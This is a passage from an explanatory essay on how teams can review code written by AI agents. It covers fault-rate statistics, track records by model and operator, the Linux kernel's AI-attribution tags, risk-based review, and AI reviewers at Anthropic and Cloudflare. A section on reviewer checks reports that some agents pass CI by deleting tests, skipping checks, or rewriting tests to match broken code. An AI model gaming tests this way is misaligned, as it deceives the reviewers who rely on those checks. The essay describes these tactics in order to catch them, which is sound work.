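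Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere, or didn't properly fix the issue even though they passed the tests. The last two problems are the most worrying for Tom, since a patch can have either one and still pass the tests.

The comparison with human developers is uneven in both directions. The agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise a patch after feedback, but METR helped the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR also expects better instructions to fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so "roughly half" may be far too pessimistic for current agents. Even if that figure changes, there will probably still be a gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer, because tests check behaviour and maintainers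 also have to keep working with the code.

### Code that works but repeats

Some weaknesses don't cause a failure. Suppose the shop already has a function that checks whether a gift voucher has expired. An agent fixing discount codes doesn't find it and writes another one. Both work, and the tests pass. Tom sees only the new function, because a diff doesn't show code the agent should have reused. If the shop later decides everything expires at noon, somebody has to remember to change both functions.

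*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that agents introduce significantly more redundant code than people do. Yet reviewers' comments on agents' changes were more often neutral or positive than their comments on human-written ones, and showed less anger and disgust. The researchers suspect that reviewers check whether the code works but not whether it duplicates existing code. The tone of the comments is weaker evidence than the duplication found in the code, since a reviewer may see no point in being angry with an agent.

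### What happens after the merge

Judging by reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, He and colleagues found no surge in bad merges at the company where output doubled. Reverts declined slightly as a share of pull requests. The number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but the number of pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

Reverts capture only some faults, though, because somebody has to notice the problem, trace it to a particular change and decide that removing the change is better than repairing it. When discount codes expired an hour early, Ruth wrote a fix, so a count of reverts would have missed the original mistake. Bug fixes at the company grew faster than pull requests as a whole, by a factor of 2.6, but He and colleagues couldn't tell how many repaired old faults and how many repaired new AI-written code. They found that in the week or two after merging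 an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. They regard this result as only suggestive because they had no data on which files each fix touched.

Bugs can also take months to appear. If an agent writes code that mishandles the last day of a summer sale and Tom merges it in October, the team may not notice until June. The company's data end in April 2026, soon after the largest increase in AI-written code, so the newest changes had the least time to fail.

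Still, He and colleagues take the revert figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that seems right for faults that show up quickly and are serious enough to undo. In the example above, Tom's tiredness raised the share of faulty changes among those he merged from 9.1% to 16.7%. A similar rise across the company would have nearly doubled the share of reverts, if developers had kept reverting the same proportion of faulty changes. Instead, the share of reverts fell slightly. The evidence comes from one company, which gave its developers AI tools without usage limits and which the researchers consider an unusually favourable case.

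It is less clear why less thorough human review did so little visible harm. Perhaps the old reviews rarely caught serious faults, as the studies at Microsoft suggested. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the agents' code may have needed less correction. There may also be harm that revert counts don't capture, such as duplicated functions, faults triggered only by unusual dates, and code that fewer people on the team understand.

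## Can a team build a track record for an agent?

The company that He and colleagues studied put the same label on all its AI-written changes, whichever model or developer produced them. Tom would learn more from a count of changes and the faults found in them than from such a label. He already keeps a similar record for Ruth in his head. The shop would first have to decide whose record to keep.

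### Choosing what the record describes

A record for the model alone grows fastest, because everyone's changes count toward it. But it would mix Ruth's careful set-up with Owen's hasty one, and their combined fault rate of 14% matched neither set-up's own rate. Adding the harness to the record helps a little, mainly by separating set-ups that differ in how often they finish with a plausible wrong answer. Adding the operator also accounts for the instructions and any checking that happens before a pull request reaches Tom.

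The kind of task may matter most. In most of the experiments with repeated runs, more than half of the variance was between tasks. If an agent handles page layouts well and time zones badly, the team needs a separate fault rate for each, and perhaps a third for the warehouse module if nobody has documented it.

Each detail added to the record makes it a better guide to the next change, but leaves fewer comparable past changes to learn from. This is a bigger problem if it takes many changes to show that an agent is reliable.

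### How many clean changes are enough?

If an agent's changes have a fault rate *p*, and faults occur independently, the chance that *n* changes in a row are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely such a run becomes. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a team finds no faults in *n* changes, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. The bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The bound is therefore about 10% after 30 clean changes and 1% after 300. A single fault raises it to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for one fault in 300 changes.

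After thirty sound changes, Tom's earlier formula gave a best guess of 2.5% for the agent's fault rate, based partly on the team's usual rate. The rule of three uses only the agent's own changes and gives an upper bound on its fault rate. The difference matters most where faults take longest to repair. If a fault in the payment code takes 20 hours to repair, close reading is worthwhile above a fault rate of 2.8%, and the agent needs about 108 sound changes to bring the upper bound down to that rate.

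At the pace He and colleagues recorded, about 40 AI-written changes per person each month, five people would produce 400 in two months. Suppose those changes are split evenly across two models, two harnesses, four kinds of task and three parts of the codebase. The last column shows the exact bound if nobody finds a fault, because the rule of three is too rough for very small numbers of changes.

| What the record describes | Categories | Changes in each | Upper bound on the fault rate |
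|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-written changes | 1 | 400 | 0.7% |
| Model | 2 | 200 | 1.5% |
| Model and harness | 4 | 100 | 3.0% |
| Operator | 5 | 80 | 3.7% |
| Operator, model and harness | 20 | 20 | 14% |
| The same, plus kind of task | 80 | 5 | 45% |
| The same, plus part of the codebase | 240 | 1 or 2 | 78–95% |

The narrowest categories are useless by themselves, even at a company where developers submit many changes. But the shop can start each narrow category at the fault rate of a broader one and adjust it as evidence comes in, which statisticians call partial pooling. Tom did this when he started Owen at the team's 10%. If the agent's overall fault rate is also 10%, and two of the five date changes that Ruth made with it were faulty, the same formula gives her next one a (1 + 2) / (10 + 5), or 20%, chance of being faulty. This is well below the raw 40%, but high enough to justify a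 close reading.

The shop should therefore record every detail separately, even those it doesn't use yet. It can combine categories later, but it can't split the changes by model if nobody recorded the model.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The rule of three holds only if each change is an independent test of the agent, but changes often come in groups. An operator may split one job into ten pull requests that all rely on the same notes and the same understanding of the pricing rules. If 300 clean changes came from 30 such jobs, and the changes in each job were always either all sound or all faulty, the shop would have only 30 independent observations, and the bound would rise from 1% back to 10%. Real changes probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Changes made in the same season can also share a blind spot, since an agent that mishandles the switch to summer time could look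 faultless all winter.

The bound also assumes that the team would have noticed any faults. If the team notices only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes about 3/(*dn*). When Tom skims the agent's work and customers report few problems, *d* might be 20%, and 300 apparently clean changes would support only the claim that under 5% of changes are faulty.

Faults can stay hidden for many years, even in important software. In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, investigated a reported bug in one of its libraries. According to Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds "Did What I Preach", Used AI To Make Code Decipherable* (2026), his tests confirmed the bug and found three more, all of which dated from the library's first version in 2013. A track record that counted this code as sound after three months, or even ten years, would have been wrong.

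### Auditing merged changes at random

A team can estimate how much its reviews miss by picking merged changes at random and having someone who didn't review them read them closely. The sample has to be random because picking suspicious-looking changes would make the agent seem worse than it is, and picking easy ones would make it seem better.

Suppose a team merges 400 of the agent's changes and later learns of faults in eight, or 2%. It then audits 40 of the 400 and finds faults in four, or 10%. If a close reading catches 60% of faults, the true rate is about 17%, and ordinary use has revealed about one fault in eight. If each audited change takes 20 minutes to read, the audit takes a little over 13 hours, an average of two minutes per merged change.

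Forty changes are too few for a precise answer. If four of them have faults, the rate of detectable faults could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. Even so, the audit would show that the shop's recorded 2% is probably too low. It also guards against the misplaced trust that Willison worries about, because the shop doesn't check less as the agent's successes accumulate. The shop should audit Ruth's hand-written changes at the same rate to keep the comparison fair.

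### When a new model arrives

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. An operator who switched to each model on its release day and made 40 changes a month would have made about 80 with Opus 5. If all 80 were clean, they would support a claim that the fault rate was under 4%. If a tenth of them involved date handling, those eight clean changes would support only a claim of under 31% for that kind of work. Many faults would also surface after the switch to Opus 5.5, so the operator could not rely on the record for Opus 5 until they had stopped using it.

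A team can delay an update, but perhaps not for long. In a July 2026 message, *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, kernel developer Christian Brauner alludes to the recent disappearance of certain models.

Throwing the old record away would waste evidence, because the operator, the instructions and the codebase may all be the same as before. Keeping it at full value would assume that the new model makes the same mistakes. Between these extremes, a team can multiply the old counts by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. With *k* faults in *n* changes since the update, Tom's estimate becomes

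(1 + *k* + *w* × old faults) / (10 + *n* + *w* × old changes)

Suppose two of the 80 changes made with Opus 5 were faulty, and Tom gives all 80 a quarter of their original weight when the agent switches to Opus 5.5. His estimate of the fault rate rises from 3.3% to 5% that day because he is now less sure. If three of the first 20 changes with Opus 5.5 are faulty, his estimate rises to 9%. It would be 5.5% if he had kept the old record at full weight, and 13.3% if he had discarded it.

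The quarter is a guess, but the shop can improve on it by rerunning a fixed set of its own past tasks on both versions, much as Dan and colleagues suggest for benchmark tasks. For each task, it restores the code to its state before the original fix, hides the later history so the agent can't look up the answer, and gives the agent the original request. It should run each task several times, because results vary, and should both run the tests and check for any faults that emerged after the original merge. If the two versions succeed and fail on the same tasks, the shop should give the old record a high weight.

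These reruns take hours instead of months. They are better at finding particular weaknesses than at ranking versions. Suppose that, on 50 tasks, the new version solves eight that the old one failed and fails two that the old one solved. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. But if both new failures involve time zones, Tom knows to check time zones in the next discount change.

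### Recording where each change came from

None of this works unless each change is labelled with the model version, harness, operator and kind of task, and somebody links each escaped defect to the change that caused it. The Linux kernel project tried to collect some of this information in public. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* told contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model version if they had used AI. Contributors also had to review the code themselves and add their own sign-off, which agents were not allowed to add. A properly labelled patch (a proposed change, usually sent by e-mail) therefore identified the agent, the model and the operator.

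Few contributors complied. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* reports that LWN, a news site that covers the kernel, found the tag on only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes made for version 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate, or about 10%. LWN thinks the real share of AI-assisted work is much higher. Some contributors had never read the rule, while others knew it but feared a backlash.

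Missing labels make a record misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose that 50 of every 100 changes are AI-written but only 10 are tagged, and that 20% of AI-written and 10% of human-written changes are faulty. The 90 untagged changes include 40 AI-written ones, so 14.4% of them are faulty. A team that treated them all as human-written would underestimate the gap between agents and people. The tagged changes may not be typical either. Brauner complains that, apart from core contributors, most people don't disclose their use of AI, so the record would mostly reflect how experienced kernel developers use it.

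Brauner also asked what the model names were for, and objected that they gave AI companies free advertising in the project's history. He proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". Jonathan Corbet, the documentation's maintainer, put the proposal forward for wider discussion in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026) and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before accepting patches. In reply, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording what the model had done, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". That would help a team separate kinds of work, but without the model's version the team couldn't tell whether a model update had changed anything.

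On 8 October 2026, at their annual summit in Prague, the kernel's maintainers agreed to drop the tag. They still want to know how a patch came about and suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches. By mid-October, the change to the documentation had support from several prominent maintainers but was not yet final, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*.

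A cover letter works for a reviewer deciding how to read a patch today. One developer in the mailing-list discussion *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution* wanted the information for that purpose and wrote, "I don't care about stats". To build a track record, a team needs the label later, when a fault appears and somebody wants to know which model wrote the code. The blog post *Corporate Linux* (LPAR, 2026) complains that, without tags, nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI-generated code caused a defect. Somebody could search the mailing list for the cover letter, which would help if the contributor was candid in it, but doing so for thousands of faults would be slow.

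A company can avoid much of this trouble because it chooses its developers' tools and can have the harness write the label. Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents* describes how the kernel developer Sasha Levin tried two agents without project instructions. One used its own form of attribution and the other added none, but both followed the kernel's rules once he gave them an instruction file that pointed to the documentation.

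Linking faults to their causes takes more discipline. When Ruth repairs the discount codes, she can look up which earlier change introduced the faulty comparison and note its number in her fix. Of the studies discussed so far, He and colleagues' comes closest to a published track record, because the company labelled AI-written changes and the researchers could follow reverts. But they couldn't trace bug fixes to the changes that caused the bugs. LWN's count covers only labels, so it gives no fault rate for any model.

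### Is the operator's record the one that matters?

Torvalds would probably consider most of this record-keeping irrelevant. During the argument about the tag, he wrote that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use. On this view, Tom should track Ruth's record rather than the model's, because she decides what to submit and is responsible for it.

A record of the operator's work is practical to keep because Tom always knows who submitted a change, even when he doesn't know whether AI was used. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, about one in five contributors never mentioned using AI, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. The operator's record also continues through model updates and reflects the operator's own checking, which can reduce faults more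 than a better model does. Suppose an update halves an agent's fault rate from 20% to 10%. If Ruth uses the old model and repairs three quarters of the faults before submitting, 5% of her changes are faulty, while if Owen uses the new model and repairs only a tenth, 9% of his are.

If operators checked equally well, though, any difference in quality would come from the model. The experiments that compared models left the operator out, so it isn't clear which of these cases is more typical. Torvalds's experience suggests operators matter. He told the summit that it took about six months to set up his tool so that it stopped giving bad answers, and that he ends each session with a long clean-up. An operator's record can therefore also go out of date as the operator learns.

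Ruth's existing record, however, covers only code she wrote by hand. If she now submits twice as many changes, she has less time to check each one. Tom should therefore start a separate record for her work with the agent and give her old record less weight.

For a small team, I'd put the operator first.

The operator's record grows quickly and doesn't depend on a label that people might leave out. The model version should still be recorded with it, because operators who use the same model can all let the same mistake through. If Ruth, Owen and three colleagues each submit one change that mishandles the end of summer time, each of their records shows a single fault. Tom will see that the five faults have a common source only when he sorts them by model version. He will then know that other changes from that version need checking before the clocks go back.

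## How should the depth of review be set for a machine-written change?

An operator's record gives Tom an estimate of how likely the next change is to be faulty. To decide how long to spend on it, he also needs to know how likely a closer reading is to find the fault, and how much damage the fault would do if it escaped. His sums for Ruth and Owen already used all of these. Written as a rule, further review is worth its cost when

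*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the change has a fault, *d* the chance that further review finds it, *L* the loss if it escapes and *c* the cost of the review. *L* and *c* must be in the same unit, such as hours of work.

Suppose *p* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.5. A fault that hides discount codes on older phones might take the shop 40 hours to trace, repair and apologize for. Since 0.05 × 0.5 × 40 = 1, a review of up to one hour is worthwhile. A fault that charges customers twice might take 2,000 hours, which would justify a review of up to 50 hours.

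Each hour of reading that turns up nothing makes a remaining fault less likely, so Tom should stop well before 50 hours. If every hour has a 50% chance of finding a remaining fault, one clean hour lowers the chance of a fault from 5% to 2.6%. For the 40-hour fault, a second hour would save only about half an hour on average, so Tom should stop after the first. With 2,000 hours at stake, he should read for six hours, because the seventh would be the first to save less time than it takes.

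The rule also works with averages, so a shop that a single fault could bankrupt should read more than the rule suggests.

### What a quick first look is worth

Tom rarely knows the fault rate *p* for an agent's change, because the same agent can be set up carefully or carelessly. This makes a quick first check more useful than it would be if he knew *p*.

Suppose three quarters of the agent's changes come from careful set-ups and have a 2% chance of a fault, while the rest come from careless ones and have a 34% chance. The average is 10%. A close reading takes Tom an hour and finds half the faults. He can also find out from a quick look which kind of set-up produced the change.

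| Loss if a fault escapes | What Tom should do without the look | Average value of the look |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Read none closely | 0 |
| 10 hours | Read none closely | 10.5 minutes |
| 40 hours | Read all closely | 27 minutes |
| 2,000 hours | Read all closely | 0 |

When the loss is 10 hours, an hour spent closely reading an average change saves only half an hour, so without the quick look Tom should skip them all. The look picks out the careless changes, one in four, where an hour of reading saves 1.7 hours. The net gain of 0.7 hours on each of those averages out to 10.5 minutes per change. When the loss is 40 hours, the look shows Tom which changes he can skip. At the smallest and largest losses, it is useless because he would do the same whatever he saw. It would also be useless in all four rows if every change had the same 10% chance of a fault.

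The look has to be fairly accurate, though. If it were wrong about one change in ten of each kind, its value would fall to about 5 minutes in the second row and 16 in the third. If it were wrong about one in five, it would be worth less than the five minutes it might take.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, by the developer advocate Andrea Griffiths, recommends a ten-minute routine that begins with a minute or two on the list of files and the size of the diff. The reviewer uses these to decide whether the task is narrow or complex, and sets the depth of review accordingly. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes a study of 33,707 agent-written pull requests in which file types and patch size helped predict which ones would take a lot of work to review. This is some evidence that such signals are informative, but only about effort, and a change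 that is quick to review can still be wrong.

### Should the label, the risk or the operator decide?

Many reviewers say they hold a change to a stricter standard because an AI system wrote it. Griffiths's guide nearly recommends this, although she says she wants reviewers to be more deliberate, not slower. Her reasons are that an agent works without information about a team's past incidents or unwritten constraints, and that its code looks complete even when it isn't.

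The label is a good reason to read more if AI-written changes have a higher *p*. Osmani cites a comparison by CodeRabbit, a company that sells an AI reviewer. It found about 1.7 times as many issues per pull request in 320 AI-coauthored pull requests as in 150 human ones. Issues aren't the same as faults that would have escaped, and CodeRabbit benefits from the result. But if *p* rose from 5% to 8.5%, the smallest loss that justifies an hour's reading would fall from 40 hours to about 24. That would change Tom's decision only for changes with a loss between 24 and 40 hours, whereas the losses in the shop differ by a factor of 50.

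The label may be more useful for raising *d*, because Tom can use it to decide what to look for. If he knew that agents often duplicate existing checks, he would search the shop's code for an earlier voucher check.

Labels that mark changes as AI-written stop helping once nearly every change has one. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, says that in four months she hasn't seen a commit made without Claude's help. In teams that still have a mix of labelled and unlabelled changes, a stricter standard for labelled ones also gives people a reason to leave the label off, as some kernel contributors did.

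Osmani would "tier by risk, not by author". He would give a configuration change an automated style check and a glance. A change to payments would need tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and review by a human who owns that system. He mainly considers what breaks if the change is wrong, but also how long the code will be used and how many people need to understand it. His extreme case is Kun Chen, a developer working alone, who merges around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing them. Chen writes detailed plans beforehand and runs an automated check before merging. Osmani thinks this is rational for Chen but would be dangerous for a team with many users.

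*A practical guide to risk-based code review*, from the software vendor Cortex, applies the same principle to whole repositories. It recommends light or automated review for experimental code and mandatory human review for the most critical systems. This is easy to administer but crude, because even a spelling fix in a critical repository would require human review.

Setting review depth by possible loss alone ignores *p*, the probability that the change is faulty. Ruth and Owen may change the same pricing file, with the same possible loss, but Owen's change deserves a longer reading if it is four times as likely to be faulty. Possible losses can also be hard to see. For example, payments, vouchers and deliveries may all depend on a harmless-looking function that converts times between zones.

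Edward Yang, who works on the machine-learning library PyTorch, thinks that review within a team should mainly bring the people who direct the agents into agreement. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, he gives the example of a colleague submitting code that keeps guarding against errors that can't happen. Yang could have an agent remove the unnecessary checks, but he comments anyway because the colleague evidently either didn't read the code or disagrees with him about what the system guarantees. Once they agree, the colleague can have the agent fix such problems before anyone else sees them, and Yang can concentrate on how the whole system is changing.

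The rule values each change separately, so it leaves out the benefit of what an author learns from review. Suppose Tom spends half an hour explaining time zones to Owen, and Owen's fault rate falls from 20% to 15% over his next 40 changes. The shop avoids two faults, which saves ten hours at five hours each, even if the change they were discussing was sound.

Yang argues from experience and has no data on outcomes. His approach depends on colleagues working together long enough to benefit from the conversation, and on the operator being able to find ordinary faults without help. Two people can also agree on a misunderstanding.

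A team can combine much of this by setting the depth of review according to the possible loss, adjusting it for the operator's record, and using the AI label to decide what to look for. The main conflict is over clumsy but harmless code. If Owen submits an internal report page full of pointless error checks, Tom would let it through under Osmani's approach and save his time for payments. Yang would talk to Owen about it, because Owen will eventually bring the same habits to the pricing code. Tom should probably have that conversation once and then stop commenting on report pages.

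### What the operator can do before review

Osmani wants reviewers to refuse changes that arrive without a statement of purpose, test output and proof that somebody ran the code. He quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code" when reviewing an agent's pull request. If Ruth reads her agent's diff first and writes down what it should do, Tom can compare the code with her intention instead of guessing it. Yang goes further and, when he doesn't understand an agent's fix, tells the agent to try another way until the diff is obviously correct, since a new attempt takes little effort.

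Reviewers complain about operators who skip this step. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) lists poor stewardship by authors among the burdens developers reported, along with low quality, pressure to produce, and the number and size of pull requests. That supports the practice as a way to save reviewers' time, but none of these sources measures how many faults an operator's first reading removes. An agent can also write the statement of purpose, but a short call in which Ruth explains the change would be harder to fake.

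Size limits address a different failure, in which a reviewer loses track of a large change and approves it anyway. Griffiths suggests asking for a smaller pull request if the diff touches more than five unrelated files, or if the reviewer can't describe its purpose in one sentence. She would also ask for one when there is no plan, or when CI is failing and the diff changes only test files.

Indirect evidence supports keeping changes small. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, and maintainers in the Claude Code study rejected some pull requests for being too large. The five-file limit itself is only advice. Splitting a change can also hide risk. If an agent changes how the shop stores expiry times in one pull request and how it reads them in the next, each may look fine on its own even if the two don't work together.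 Tom should get the whole plan with the first pull request.

Routing by file makes sure someone who understands the affected code sees the change. The shop already does this by listing Tom as the owner of the pricing files. The rule works well when the danger is in the file that changes, but it would miss the time-zone function unless someone had listed it. The sources describe this practice but don't compare escaped defects with and without it.

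### How the reviewer can find more

A generated test may pass whether or not the code works. Griffiths therefore asks for a new test that fails on the old code, which is an easy way to show that the test detects the problem. For the discount fix, a test might apply a discount code half an hour before midnight on its last day. The test fails on the old function, which rejects the discount code, and passes with Ruth's fix.

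This doesn't catch a test that expects the wrong thing. The agent that misread "valid until 30 June" also wrote a test that expects the shop to refuse the code at noon that day. The old function accepted it at noon, so the test fails on that function and passes on the agent's version, as Griffiths requires, and Tom still has to read what the test expects.

Osmani also recommends mutation testing, in which a tool introduces small errors into the code and checks whether any test fails. If every test still passes after "before midnight" is changed to "before noon", no test checks the expiry time. He gives no figures on how many escaped defects this prevents.

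An agent can also make CI pass by weakening it. Griffiths warns that some agents remove tests, skip checks or make failing commands count as successes. She would block any such change until somebody justifies it, and would review the tests and CI settings before the application code. Osmani likewise reads test changes first because an agent may break a function and then rewrite its test to match the broken behaviour.

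Neither gives a figure for how often agents do this, but the check is so quick that it is worth doing even if the problem is rare. Suppose looking for deleted tests takes one minute and catches 90% of the faults that the deletions would have let through, and each fault takes up five hours. The check then saves more time than it takes if more than about one change in 270 has such a fault. Projects that merge some work unread tend to skip this check and let most of agents' test changes through.

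Running the program can reveal faults that neither the diff nor the tests show. Tom could set a test server's clock to one minute before midnight and try to use a discount code. For a reviewer who can't run everything, Griffiths suggests choosing the most important path through the change and tracing it from input to output, including empty and maximum values.

The agent can do some of this itself. The Japanese trade outlet @IT reports in *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* ("Still worn out by PRs?") that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, estimates that results become two to three times better when Claude can verify its own work, though this is one developer's estimate about his own product.

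### Making a missed fault cheaper

Staged release with rollback reduces *L* instead of *p*. The shop could put the new expiry function behind a flag, a setting that turns new code on or off without another release. Staff would use the function first, then a few customers, then everyone. If codes started failing, Ruth would turn the flag off.

Suppose this reduces the loss from 40 hours to 4. With *p* at 0.05 and *d* at 0.5, further review is worth only six minutes instead of an hour, so a team that can undo mistakes quickly can reasonably review less.

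But rollback works only for harm that somebody notices in time and can reverse. Turning off a flag won't recover leaked card numbers or deleted orders. A gradual release that ends in October does little against a fault that first appears on the last day of a summer sale. Changes that could cause such harm still need close reading before the merge, however good the release process is.

### A review tool with three levels

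Most review tools show a large change as one long list of edited lines, so the reviewer has to work out which parts are risky. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with the toolmaker JetBrains to design an alternative for changes that span several files. In a workshop, 17 practitioners wrote down 64 problems with reviewing AI-generated code, sorted them into groups and voted on which groups were dangerous. Trust problems got 12 of the 17 votes. The researchers argue that reviewers feel they have to read every line because an agent presents good and bad code with equal confidence.

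Seven of the practitioners returned to sketch a better tool. They arrived at three levels of review:

- An overview explains the change as a whole, with diagrams of the affected parts and a guided walk-through of the agent's reasons.
- A file view shows how risky each file and line is to change, and an AI judge marks possible problems in red, yellow or green.
- A snippet view divides the change into chunks, the smallest groups of edits that can go in together without breaking the build or the tests.

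If an agent's discount fix touched ten files and also changed gift vouchers, Tom could see the voucher change in the overview. He could use the file view to find the pricing code, then read the discount and voucher edits as separate chunks within the same pull request.

The practitioners' sketches treat rarely edited lines as riskier than lines that change often, which is questionable. By that measure, an old comment would be riskier than a pricing function that somebody edits every week. It would probably be better to have people who know the shop list the risky files. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the AI judge can also be wrong, so they want the tool to present its verdicts as uncertain.

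The researchers tested the design by showing developers an animated demonstration and asking for their opinions. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses as AI-generated. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 63% expected the tool to reduce their overall review effort and 52% expected it to make trustworthiness easier to judge. The snippet view scored highest, at 3.91 out of 5, and the overview lowest, at 3.50.

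About a third of the respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops, which may have made them more favourable. Nobody used the tool on real work, and the researchers didn't measure whether it helped anyone find faults. The results suggest that developers want help deciding where to look, but they don't show whether this design directs them to the right places.

### How the Claude Code team routes its changes

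Anthropic's Claude Code team has published one of the more detailed accounts of risk-based review in practice. All the figures in the account are self-reported, and Anthropic sells both the coding agent and a version of the AI reviewer.

In July 2026, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team described their practice on stage to Willison, who published the transcript as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Wu said that Claude Tag, an agent that works inside Slack, "lands 65%" of the product engineering team's pull requests. Code owners still manually review every change to the core of Claude Code. For example, Shihipar said that only the owner of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, can approve changes to it.

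An AI reviewer can do the whole review for the outer layers of the product. Wu said the team took more than six months to reach that point. People reviewed everything at first, and the team took them off particular files once the AI reviewer was catching 100% of the issues in those files. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases that later versions of the reviewer must pass.

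A perfect score means less if the team knows of only a few faults. By the rule of three, a reviewer that catches all of 30 known faults could still miss up to about 10% of such faults. Once people stop reading those files, the team will also learn of new faults mainly from incidents, unless it audits some merged changes at random.

In October, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) described a more formal system in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. By then Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code's code. They argue that asking whether a human read the code is an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. They want most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author, without any rise in reverts or incidents.

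Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh session. CI, an AI code review and a separate security review follow, and any of them can block the merge. A classifier, a program that sorts changes into categories, then reads the change and decides how many people must approve it. @IT gives the levels:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
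|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the system prompt | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can still send a change for human review when the risk level doesn't require it, and changes to some files always need human review. After approval, a merge queue runs the checks again on the latest version of the code, in case two changes that work separately fail together. New behaviour usually goes to Anthropic's own staff first, behind a feature flag, and is then released in stages. If something still goes wrong, the team asks which layer should have caught it.

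In the rule's terms, the classifier estimates how much human review each change should get, while flags and gradual release limit the damage from the classifier's mistakes, so a small addition behind a flag can need no approval. According to Fung, the team still wants human experts in some areas, including legal risk, security-sensitive code and judgements about what makes a good product.

Osmani, Lunt and Wang report that the number of merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). That is a good result for twice the output, but the review process may not be the only cause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, so the code may have improved. A growing share of small,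 safe changes would also lower the revert rate. Feature flags would too, since a developer who turns off a faulty feature may not need to revert the change.

Review's other purpose is to help colleagues understand the code, and here the team gains less. Osmani, Lunt and Wang name both purposes but write mainly about finding faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights their claim that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Hardly anyone can do that in a large project, with or without agents, but Yang wants review to maintain a shared picture of what the system should do, and a change that merges without human approval adds nothing to that picture. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) objects that every automated reviewer in the process is also Claude, which matters if the author and the reviewer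 share blind spots.

Mistakes in deciding which changes need human review matter more as the number of changes grows. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks 1% of payment changes as low risk, 5% of payment changes are faulty, and the automated checks miss those faults. A shop that merges 20 payment changes a month would let a faulty one through unread about once in eight years. A company that merges 2,000 a month would let one through about every month. The shop could manage with a short list of files that always need a human reviewer, but the larger company would also need a second check on the classifier.

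## How much of the checking can an AI reviewer take over?

The Claude Code team stopped having people read certain files once an AI reviewer was catching every known issue in them. Tom's shop could save much of his time the same way, but only if the AI reviewer found most of the faults without raising so many false alarms that the real faults were hard to spot. Many of the published figures come from companies that sell or run AI reviewers, though researchers have also tested these systems on bugs that people had already found.

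### From the diff to a verdict

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare describes its system in unusual detail in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). Suppose Ruth submitted her discount fix there. A program would first remove files that aren't worth reading, such as lists of library versions and most machine-generated code. It would then choose reviewers based on the size of the change. A change of up to ten lines gets one general reviewer, while a change of more than 100 lines, or one that touches any security-related file, gets up to seven specialists. Ruth's 20-line change falls between those sizes, so a few reviewers would read it, including one for code quality and one for documentation.

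Each specialist is a language model working in its own session, with instructions on what to look for and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, must leave out risks that depend on unlikely conditions. The specialists read the relevant parts of the diff, can search the rest of the project, and label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion.

A stronger model, the coordinator, then merges duplicate findings and drops nitpicks and speculation. If a finding is uncertain, it reads the source code to check. It approves changes that have only suggestions or a minor warning, withdraws its approval if several warnings form a risky pattern, and blocks the merge if it finds anything critical. A human reviewer can override it by commenting "break glass". Cloudflare says the system doesn't replace human review, at least with current models.

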